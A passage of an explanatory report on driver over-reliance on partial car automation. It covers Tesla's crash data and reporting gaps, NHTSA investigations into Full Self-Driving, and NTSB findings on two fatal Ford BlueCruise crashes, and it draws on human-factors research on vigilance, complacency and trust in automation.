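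Tesla's published rates are also usually given as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device deployed, as NHTSA points out. In national data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla's rate with a rate for all police-reported crashes would therefore make Teslas look five or six times safer even if they were equally safe. Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven manually avoids this mistake, because both rates count the same kind of crash, but it still leaves out most of the less serious crashes.

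Tesla's count of serious crashes is incomplete as well. The company learns of most crashes through telematics, the data a car sends to its manufacturer over the mobile network. This requires a signal and an antenna that has survived the crash. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telematics had missed. These gaps could bias a comparison between Autopilot and manual driving if crashes in one mode are missed more often than in the other. That may be the case, because a car on a remote highway is more likely than one in a town both to be on Autopilot and to be out of range.

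Comparing cars instead of miles gives better evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as AEB. After adjusting for things like headlight quality, it found no lower crash rate in the Level 2 cars, according to the NTSB's 2026 Ford report. This design avoids the road-type problem because each car's crashes count whether or not the automation was on. However, the effect of a system that drivers seldom use would be hard to detect this way. The BMWs dated from 2013 to 2017 and the Nissans from 2017 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems or for Tesla's.

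Independent researchers cannot calculate a reliable crash rate for Autopilot because only Tesla has the mileage. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report both crashes and the miles their cars drive with automation on. NHTSA began requiring crash reports in 2021 but never required the mileage. In 2026 the NTSB closed its request and recorded NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

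### Crashes that never reach the database

The crash reports also have large gaps. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85 percent of the total for all manufacturers. The next highest company reported 99, and nine companies reported fewer than ten each. The NTSB doubted that differences in how well the systems drive could explain such uneven counts, since more than half of new cars from the other major carmakers can also have Level 2 systems.

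A more likely explanation is that most carmakers seldom find out when their cars crash. Telematics alerted Tesla to 83 percent of the crashes it reported. Ford reported 35 and listed telematics as the source for two. One of those involved a vehicle Ford was using to test a system under development, and the driver had reported the other, according to its written description. Ford's telematics did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off, because Ford had not designed it to find reportable crashes. The company learned of the fatal San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it.

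Tesla's share falls from 85 percent to a little over half when crashes that manufacturers found through telematics are excluded. The NTSB's percentages imply that about 420 of Tesla's reports came from other sources, such as complaints and the media, compared with about 320 for all other companies. This adjustment is rough because some crashes that telematics caught first would have been discovered anyway. But it suggests that much of the 85 percent reflects how thoroughly Tesla's cars report their crashes. NHTSA avoided this problem in EA22-002 by not relying on a simple comparison of companies' report counts.

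A company can also know about a crash without knowing whether the automation was on. Federal rules do not require event data recorders to store this. In the two Ford cases, the NTSB and the police needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was running. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new car models to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA planned to propose additional recording for partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB now wants NHTSA to require the recording and a telematic system that notifies the manufacturer of any reportable crash.

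Tesla has also reported crashes late. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. The company should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. Many of the reports had arrived in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

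The public sees even less than NHTSA does. Tesla withholds the written account, the software version and whether the road was suitable for the system from virtually all of its Level 2 reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no written accounts. Lambert, who writes for Electrek, identifies some of the Tesla crashes by matching the time, city, vehicle and outcome in the reports with local news. He can then confirm that a particular fatal crash is in the federal data, but he cannot learn what the driver was doing.

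### The Full Self-Driving investigations

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more than Autopilot, since it also changes lanes and responds to traffic signals, but it is still a Level 2 system.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD after four crashes in poor visibility (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and is required before the agency can pursue a recall. By then NHTSA had nine reports of related crashes, one fatal and two with injuries, and was examining six more (Just Auto, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

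This NHTSA investigation concerns whether the car warns the driver when its cameras can't see properly. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 to rely on cameras alone, and added software to detect when glare, dust or something similar impaired them. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, according to the agency's filing, excerpted in Briefly's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on the cusp of a recall*. Tesla began working on an update in 2024, but NHTSA did not know which cars had received it. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* adds that the agency was also concerned that Tesla might be under-reporting such crashes. NHTSA was still gathering evidence on 2 July 2026, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

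These crashes could also involve over-reliance, since a driver watching the road can see glare or dust and take over without waiting for a warning. But glare may keep a camera from detecting the road without bothering the driver, who then has no reason to suspect a problem. In that case, the fault would lie mostly with the warning. Nine crashes are too few to show which situation is more common.

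In October 2025, NHTSA announced a separate investigation into traffic violations by FSD. It covers 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports of violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to a Xinhua story carried by Sina Auto, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Fourteen of those reports involved crashes, and 23 people were injured. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Even an attentive driver may take over too late in this situation, because he normally expects the car to brake and may be too close to stop by the time he is sure that it won't.

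### The latest fatal crashes

Tesla's Level 2 crash reports have risen sharply. Electrek counted 236 crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal, and called this a record (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Its figure for September was 264. Its database then held 4,669 Tesla reports since 2019, 69 of them marked as fatal (UA.News, *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*). By comparison, the NTSB's figures for July 2021 to December 2025 average about 45 a month.

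The increase could mean that more Teslas are using these systems for more miles, that drivers are supervising them less, or that Tesla is catching and reporting more crashes since it repaired its data collection. Lambert finds the trend worrying but accepts that Tesla probably has more driver-assistance miles than any other carmaker, so a high count is not necessarily a bad sign. Without mileage data, none of these explanations can be ruled out.

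The individual reports show how little the "Verified Engaged" label establishes. In one, a Model 3 hit an overturned truck on Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, on 31 May 2026, killing two of the car's passengers and a man who had stopped to help the truck driver. The car's recorded speed was 71 mph. An obstacle lying across a highway fits the pattern in EA22-002, but Tesla withheld its account, so it is unclear which system was on or when the truck came into view. In another, a Model X left a road in Naples on 30 September and hit a traffic-light pole, killing a passenger. The police had not determined the cause, and UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* notes that the system's status alone does not establish the cause. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, again complained that the redacted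 records reveal little.

In two crashes from October 2025, other traffic hit a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway, once in Arizona and once in Florida. Both Tesla drivers died. The automation could have braked for something that wasn't there. But TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* points out that the drivers could also have fallen asleep or had a medical emergency, and that the car might then have stopped because they were not responding. In that case, the automation would have been doing roughly what its designers intended when a driver stops supervising it.

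EA22-002 gives another reason not to treat every fatal report as a case of over-reliance. NHTSA placed fewer than half of the 29 fatal crashes it reviewed in the frontal-collision group. Seven were unrelated to the investigation or happened without Autopilot fully on, and another vehicle was at fault in four.

### The Katy crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove through the front wall of a house near Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, the NTSB said the driver had accelerated into the house, while Avila's daughter and son-in-law said he had told law enforcement that he had engaged Autopilot before the crash. The family's account alone would suggest that the car drove itself into the house while its driver trusted it to turn.

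Four days later, Tesla said instead that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down and holding it there until the collision. Tesla had an obvious interest in this version, but the NTSB's preliminary report in July confirmed the main point from the car's electronic data. The driver had pressed the pedal to 100 percent, and the car was doing more than 70 mph on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* adds that the car went straight on at a junction where traffic has to turn right.

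The first report was misleading. FSD had been on, but it did not make the car accelerate. A fatal crash falls under the Standing General Order if a Level 2 system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the driver had since overridden the system. A crash like this can therefore enter the federal data as one involving driver assistance. Someone counting entries could not tell it apart from a crash in which the driver left the driving to the system and the car hit a truck.

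The later headline can also mislead, because a driver can override a system and still rely on it too much. In the Key Largo case, George McGee was pressing the accelerator and still expected his Tesla to brake for an obstacle. The pedal data from Katy do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator or what he thought the car would do. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter.

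The investigation of a crash in Fairfield, California, is still at the stage the Katy investigation had reached in its first few days. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. If so, the crash would be an extreme example of over-reliance, and it would raise the question of why the car had not detected that he was asleep. But according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was running. The main evidence that it was running was the driver's own statement.

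## Why did camera monitoring not prevent the two Ford crashes?

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es running hands-free on BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The crashes killed three people. The Teslas in the earlier fatal crashes had monitored attention by measuring torque on the steering wheel, but the Fords had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes. The camera was working in both crashes, and the software rated both drivers as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact.

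### How the car watched its driver

BlueCruise has two modes. Drivers can use the hands-required mode on most roads with clear lane markings, at up to 113 mph, and the car checks both their grip on the wheel and their gaze. The hands-free mode works only on mapped highways, at up to 80 mph. The driver has to touch the wheel only to switch it on, and after that the camera is the only check on attention.

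The camera sits on top of the steering column, facing the driver. The software estimates which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windshield, the central touchscreen, the instrument panel, a side window or the footwell. Only looking at the windshield counts as attentive. When the driver looks anywhere else, a timer starts, and after five seconds the car shows a visual alert and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, where the visual alert appears, the chime sounds only after another three seconds. If the driver still doesn't look back at the windshield, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes to 6 mph or a complete stop.

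At 74.7 mph, the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car travels about 548 feet in the five seconds between the driver looking down and the first alert. It needs about 431 feet to stop, given the 1.5-second reaction and 0.7 g braking assumed in earlier sections. A driver who looks down when a stopped car is 548 feet ahead will hit it at about the moment the alert appears.

The rule for resetting the timer was a more serious weakness. According to the NTSB, looking at the windshield for 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer to zero. A driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for an hour without an alert, despite looking away 96 percent of the time.

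### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following his Ford's directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane. The Ford hit it from behind at 74.7 mph, 4.7 mph over the limit, and killed the Honda's driver. Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

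The Ford's monitoring module recorded where the driver was looking during the last five seconds before the crash. The table shows this record alongside the remaining distance to the point of impact at 74.7 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Duration (seconds) | Distance to the Honda at the start (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Central screen | 1.4 | 548 |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 | 394 |
| 3.2 | Central screen | 1.6 | 351 |
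| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 | 175 |
| 1.2 | Central screen | 1.0 | 131 |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 | 22 |

He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. (One passage of the NTSB report gives 0.4 seconds for his total time looking at the road, but the glances it lists elsewhere add up to one second.) Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend. Each glance at the road reset the timer, so it never got past 1.6 seconds, and the software rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

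Glances this short are poor protection against an unexpected hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in which people briefly viewed road scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. The Ford driver's task was harder in one respect because it was dark and he had to recognise that the car ahead was not moving. His main clue was how quickly the car grew in his view, which is hard to judge in 0.4 seconds.

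By the first of these glances at the road, he was already too close to stop normally. If he had begun to react then, he would have hit the Honda at about 28 mph, a far less severe impact. His best chance came earlier, because the road was straight and lit and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or nearly 12 seconds. According to Ford's telematics, the car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. At the second alert the Honda was still almost 900 feet away, so he had about four seconds to notice it and begin to react.

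The camera therefore warned him in time to stop. How he used those four seconds is unclear, because the telematics sent their last sample six seconds before impact and the detailed record begins a second later. He may have looked up, assumed the Honda was moving, and gone back to the screen.

The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This seems slightly too high, because an alert 29 seconds before impact was triggered by a look that began at least five seconds earlier, so most of that look fell outside the 30 seconds. Counting only time within the 30 seconds, the data show that he looked away for at least ten. Even that is a third of the time, yet the car responded to his second long look with the same first-stage alert it had given for the first.

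Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and prompted the driver to hold the wheel. He did so within two seconds each time. Like the Tesla driver in Williston, he seems to have responded to the car's alerts without becoming much more attentive.

The navigation screen is the most likely distraction. The driver told Ford that he might have glanced at it for directions, though he also said that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". Investigators could not obtain the records of a second phone he was carrying, but the camera recorded him looking at the screen. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. A photograph taken two seconds before impact shows one eye apparently closed and the other partly open, which could suggest drowsiness, but the gaze record shows him looking at the screen at that moment, and lowered eyelids could look closed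 to a camera facing him.

Another driver narrowly avoided the Honda shortly before the crash. She estimated that she was travelling at 65 to 70 mph and said she changed lanes faster than usual to get around it. Her experience supports the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver could at least have begun to steer or brake.

### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95 through a work zone, where the speed limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

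The camera alerted the Ford driver 26 seconds before impact, and three seconds later her eyes were back on the road. Throughout the last five seconds, it recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the windshield, yet she neither braked nor steered. A photograph taken two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her forearms near the top of the steering wheel and a dark rectangular object in her left hand. The NTSB thought the object was probably a phone. Her phone records show that she was not calling or texting, but they would not show whether she was using other apps, and police could not download the phone's data.

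Investigators tested whether the camera would detect a phone held in that position. In November 2024, they sat a man in a stationary Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, and adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash photograph. He held a six-inch phone above the wheel, in one orientation and then the other, and looked at a series of points while a display showed how the software classified his gaze.

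| Where he looked | Without a phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phone | Not applicable | Windshield | Windshield |
| Lower part of the windshield | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Just below the windshield, right side | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windshield, left side | Instruments | Alternated between instruments and windshield | Instruments |

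The software was generally good at distinguishing the windshield from the area just below it, but it classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The camera measures the direction of the driver's gaze but not how far away the driver is focusing. It also points at the driver's face, so it cannot see a phone between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

The test used one driver, three inches taller than the woman in the crash, in a stationary car. This is enough to show that she could have looked at a phone without triggering an alert. It does not establish that she was looking at one, and the photograph captures only one moment.

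She had also been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of the blood. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to estimate a whole-blood level of 0.105, then added back the alcohol her body would have removed since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 per hour. This gave an estimated level of 0.14 to 0.19 at impact. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. Another blood test found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but the records do not include the time of the sample, and in frequent users THC can stay in the blood well after its effects have worn off.

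Ford had not designed the camera to detect drowsiness or impairment. A separate Ford feature checks the driver's steering for signs of low alertness, but it works only when a person is steering. Because the driver was using BlueCruise, the one feature that might have detected low alertness was not working.

Prosecutors charged her with DUI homicide, which means causing a death while driving under the influence. Newsday reported that the case still had no trial date when the NTSB presented its findings at the end of March 2026.

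### Why neither car braked

Both cars were travelling faster than 65 mph, and at that speed their adaptive cruise control was designed to ignore stationary vehicles. Only automatic emergency braking, which was switched on in both cars, could have slowed them. It required the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, from its combined camera and radar data before it would brake.

In Philadelphia, the car recorded what its sensors detected in the final two seconds. At first they were tracking a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. For about the next second, the record shows no vehicle ahead. The Elantra appeared 0.4 seconds before impact, 49 feet away, and the system gave it a confidence level of 0. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if the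 driver heard it.

A photograph from the Ford's forward-facing camera, taken one second before impact, shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead and what appears to be a person beside it. But the camera software did not identify a threat. The late detection probably came from the radar alone, which may not have been enough to trigger automatic emergency braking.

Much less is certain about the San Antonio crash, because the module that stores this data failed to record it. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. The remaining data show only that AEB was on and sent no braking command. The sensors may have missed the Honda or detected it with too little confidence.

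Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect AEB systems of this generation to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The Mach-E had done well in safety tests, but the American tests of AEB with a stopped car ahead only went up to 25 mph, and the European ones to about 50 mph, so the ratings didn't show buyers what the car would do at 75 mph.

Speed was especially important in Philadelphia. At the 45 mph limit, the cruise control's design would not have made it ignore the Elantra, and the NTSB concluded that the warning and AEB would have been more likely to help. The car also had a function that could adjust its speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise did not require it, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that this function was off because the car was going more than 20 mph over. That inference assumes the car had detected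 the 45 mph signs. If the function had instead used Ford's map, which still listed the limit as 55 mph, it would have permitted 75 mph.

### Could the drivers have known?

The owner's manual told drivers clearly enough that they had to watch the road, but it was much less clear about what would happen if they didn't. According to the NTSB, the manual said that the collision warning and AEB worked for moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. It cautioned that they might perform worse in some conditions, including at night, and listed "vehicles at night without tail lights" as hard to detect. It did not mention particular difficulty with stationary vehicles or the 65 mph limit on the cruise control.

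A careful reader of the manual could therefore have expected the car to brake in San Antonio. The evidence suggests that at least some of the Honda's rear lights were on, so the warning about unlit vehicles might not have seemed relevant. The NTSB called the manual's information "somewhat conflicting" and could not tell whether the systems should have been expected to work in these crashes, so an owner with only the manual could not have told either.

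The NTSB inferred that the San Antonio driver over-relied on BlueCruise partly from evidence that he understood what it could and couldn't do. He had bought the car new, had driven it almost 12,000 miles, and showed some knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford. But he had no obvious way to learn about the 65 mph limit. He probably knew he was supposed to watch the road, but not how little the car would do if he didn't. That would make over-reliance a more plausible explanation, since he had reason to think the car was more capable than it was, but it would also make the mistake less clearly his own.

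### How far was Philadelphia a case of over-reliance?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda. It attributed this failure to distraction, likely from the navigation system, "stemming from overreliance" on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane, possibly because its driver was impaired.

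The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash as the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and her distraction, likely by her phone. It again attributed the distraction to over-reliance on BlueCruise, and also to misuse of it. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limit function properly with BlueCruise. The probable cause statement for neither Ford crash lists the weaknesses of the driver monitoring, although the report's findings criticise them. In the Mountain View case, the NTSB did include Tesla's ineffective monitoring in its statement.

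In the press release announcing these findings, the NTSB (2026) said over-reliance had contributed to both crashes. The evidence for the Philadelphia crash is much weaker. In the full report, the NTSB inferred over-reliance there from the earlier alert and from the way the driver seems to have held her phone, which would have kept the camera from detecting it. But drivers of ordinary cars also hold phones at the top of the wheel so they can see some of the road. Investigators never interviewed the Philadelphia driver and could not determine how familiar she was with BlueCruise, so they had no direct evidence that she knew how to avoid its alerts. Yet the report later states that lack of familiarity was not a factor in either crash.

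She had also switched the system on only 1 minute and 43 seconds before impact, in hands-required mode, and was in hands-free mode 17 seconds later, according to the log. The log recorded her eyes as off the road at three points in the ten seconds before she switched it on, while the car was travelling at 77 mph. These readings may be default values that the log used while BlueCruise was off. If they are genuine, she was looking away from the road before the car took over the steering, though she may have been looking for the controls.

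Alcohol could explain nearly everything she did wrong. Drunk drivers speed, use their phones and miss hazards even in cars with no automation. BlueCruise contributed most clearly by keeping the car in its lane around a bend while she was apparently holding a phone. Without it, she would have had to steer and might have looked up sooner. This is a reason to think the automation helped cause the crash, but it doesn't show how much she trusted it.

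It is also uncertain how well a sober driver would have done at her speed. A driver could see at least 524 feet ahead, or about five seconds of travel at 71 mph. Stopping from that speed takes about 397 feet, which leaves just over a second to notice the problem. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra for part of those five seconds, and the Genesis driver swerved, lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would likely have had time to react at the 45 mph limit. At 71 mph, paying attention might have made the crash less severe without preventing it.

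The San Antonio crash is therefore much better evidence of over-reliance. Police found no signs of intoxication in the driver, though they did not run a blood test, and he was driving close to the speed limit. He had a clear view for nearly 12 seconds and spent at least part of that time reading a screen. Over-reliance is still an inference, but there are far fewer competing explanations.

### Ford's response

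A Ford spokesperson told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The company said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations.

Ford's statement is compatible with most of the NTSB's criticism. Investigators found no broken equipment apart from the module that failed to record the San Antonio crash. Ford had designed the timer to reset after a brief glance and the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The NTSB objected to the design and asked Ford to change the monitoring in its new vehicles. It also gave Ford credit for restricting hands-free driving to suitable highways and for using a camera, which it considered better than relying on steering torque alone.

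Carrier Management (2026) reported that NHTSA, which can seek a recall, had also been investigating BlueCruise since 2025. Finding no broken equipment would not clear Ford, because NHTSA also considers foreseeable misuse when it looks for a defect, as it did in its first Autopilot case.

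## Why do people stop watching a system they were told to watch?

The drivers in the Tesla and Ford crashes, and the operator in Tempe, knew or could easily have found out that they were supposed to be watching. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied why people in that position stop watching, first with radar operators and later with pilots and industrial plant staff. Most of the ideas investigators now apply to drivers come from that research.

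### Watching for rare events

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed more signals the longer they kept watch. He built a simulated display called the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. Volunteers watched it for two hours and reported each double jump, which happened about a dozen times every half-hour. Mackworth (1948) found that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

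A road gives drivers more reason to look than the blank dial in the Clock Test gave Mackworth's volunteers. But supervising a car is harder in another way, because the car may go weeks without making a dangerous mistake, while the volunteers saw a signal every few minutes. Attention may also start to decline early. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* reports changes over simulated drives of only ten minutes, though it cautions that they could take longer to appear in a real car.

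The vigilance decrement affects people who are trying to watch, so it explains only some of the crashes. It could explain why a diligent operator notices a pedestrian a second late near the end of a shift. It is a poor explanation for the Tempe crash, because the operator's television show was playing before the car reached a public road, and for the Delray Beach crash, because the driver had been using Autosteer for only ten seconds.

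### The ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it. They then leave people to do whatever they could not automate, which usually includes noticing when the automation fails. Bainbridge (1983) described the consequences in *Ironies of Automation*. She was a psychologist at University College London and was writing mainly about industrial plants, but much of her argument applies to cars.

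Drawing on Mackworth's research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect failures, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator is unlikely to, because people don't monitor a machine effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, the Williston driver touched the wheel when his Tesla prompted him to, but still didn't watch the road.

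When a computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. In a car, the result often looks acceptable until it is too late. A car that is about to brake for a stopped truck and a car that has not detected the truck behave the same way until braking should begin. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for this kind of reason.

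She also argued that a process that can go wrong within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Her example was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft, whose crew may have longer to work out what is happening. Cars are closer to the reactor; in Mountain View, the driver had 5.9 seconds after Autosteer turned towards the barrier.

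Bainbridge overstated the vigilance research when she called monitoring for rare failures "humanly impossible". Mackworth's volunteers got worse at detecting double jumps but still caught most of them. Her conclusion holds if a single missed failure is intolerable, as it may be in a reactor. For cars, we need to know what share of failures drivers miss and how that share changes as the cars improve.

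Suppose a car crashes whenever it needs the driver to intervene and the driver fails to. The average distance between crashes is then the average distance between needed interventions divided by the share of them that the driver misses.

| Miles between rescues | Share missed | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 20,000 |

The second car's software is ten times better than the first's, yet the car crashes twice as often. The third car's software is a hundred times better than the first's, but the car is only twice as safe because its driver is so much worse at supervising.

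A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would have to rescue the first car about twice a week and the third about once a year, so he would understandably watch the first more closely. But even if he never watched the third car, it would crash once every 10,000 miles, so it could not be more dangerous than the first. Better automation makes supervised driving more dangerous only if the share of rescues that drivers miss grows faster than the number of rescues needed falls. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether this has happened with any car on sale.

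### When there is something else to do

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In a simple computer flight simulation, volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults and dealt with them. The volunteers had to catch any faults it missed. For some volunteers, the system missed the same share of faults throughout, while for others it alternated between more and less reliable periods. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with the steady system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures.

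A later experiment with twelve participants tested whether people missed failures simply because the automated gauges were at the edge of the display. The researchers put the gauges in the centre. For six participants, the automation caught 87.5 percent of faults throughout. For the other six, its detection rate alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent. The participants with the steady system still monitored it poorly.

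This research compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability varied, so it doesn't directly show that people pay less attention to a more reliable machine. Even at its best, the automation missed one fault in eight, which would be intolerable in a car. For broader support, Onnasch and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 18 studies from aviation and industrial control, and found that more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of what was happening and less able to recover when it failed.

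When the volunteers in the 1993 study only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very well, however reliable the automation was. This seems to contradict Bainbridge, but the sessions were short and the failures were frequent. The result also suggests that complacency is partly a decision about where to direct attention. A person with three tasks neglects the one that seems to run without help. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

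A driver using partial automation is supposed to have only one task, but a phone or navigation screen easily becomes another. Uber deliberately gave its operators a second task when it removed the other employee from the car and put a tablet on the dashboard. The 1993 result suggests that this change was risky even for conscientious operators, although the operator in Tempe was watching her own phone, not the tablet.

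### How trust builds

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) describes trust as an attitude about whether a machine will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People judge a machine largely by how it has performed, so a run of trips without failures tends to increase their trust.

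Drivers reasonably learn from experience, but they learn little about rare failures from ordinary trips. Suppose a car makes dangerous mistakes at random, on average once every 1,000 miles. About one driver in 20 would complete 3,000 miles without seeing a mistake. That driver might feel very sure of the car, although it is far too unreliable to drive unsupervised. Experience is even less informative when a failure depends on a particular situation, such as when the Fords' cruise control encountered a stationary car.

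A failure reduces trust, but perhaps not for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) gave people three simulated drives with a Level 3 system. Their trust fell immediately after the automation failed, then recovered fully. They had also monitored the system more closely when the drive was riskier. A Level 3 system lets people do other things until it asks for help, so Level 2 drivers might react differently. Still, the result fits the account of the Mountain View driver's family, who said he had complained about Autopilot steering towards the barrier he later hit.

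People who trust automation more seem to look away more. *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used a questionnaire to divide 48 drivers in Dalian, China, into high-trust and low-trust groups. In a simulator, the high-trust group paid more attention to videos and other visual tasks unrelated to driving. It is unclear whether trust caused the distraction, since someone who wants to watch a video has a motive to believe the car can manage.

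### Looking at the hazard and still crashing

Trust can also affect a driver who is watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this in three experiments with 106 drivers on a track in Sweden. Each driver supervised a Volvo that followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 43 mph. The car ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a full garbage bag about 200 feet away. This is the same kind of event as the Culver City crash, in which a Tesla hit a parked fire truck.

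In the first experiment, drivers received little guidance. The researchers told 30 people to supervise the car but also told them it was designed to drive itself for the whole trip. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and the longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. The Volvo braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody crashed, but only six of the 30 drivers steered to avoid the inflatable car.

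In the other two experiments, the car did not brake or warn the driver about the obstacle. The researchers gave 76 drivers clearer instructions, and reminders if they looked away too much. Sixty of the 76 also had half an hour of training, including videos of situations the car could not handle. Half of those 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders got drivers to look at the road much more, and nobody fell asleep, but 21 of the 76 (28 percent) still hit the obstacle.

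| Experiment | Hands on wheel required | Drivers | Crashes |
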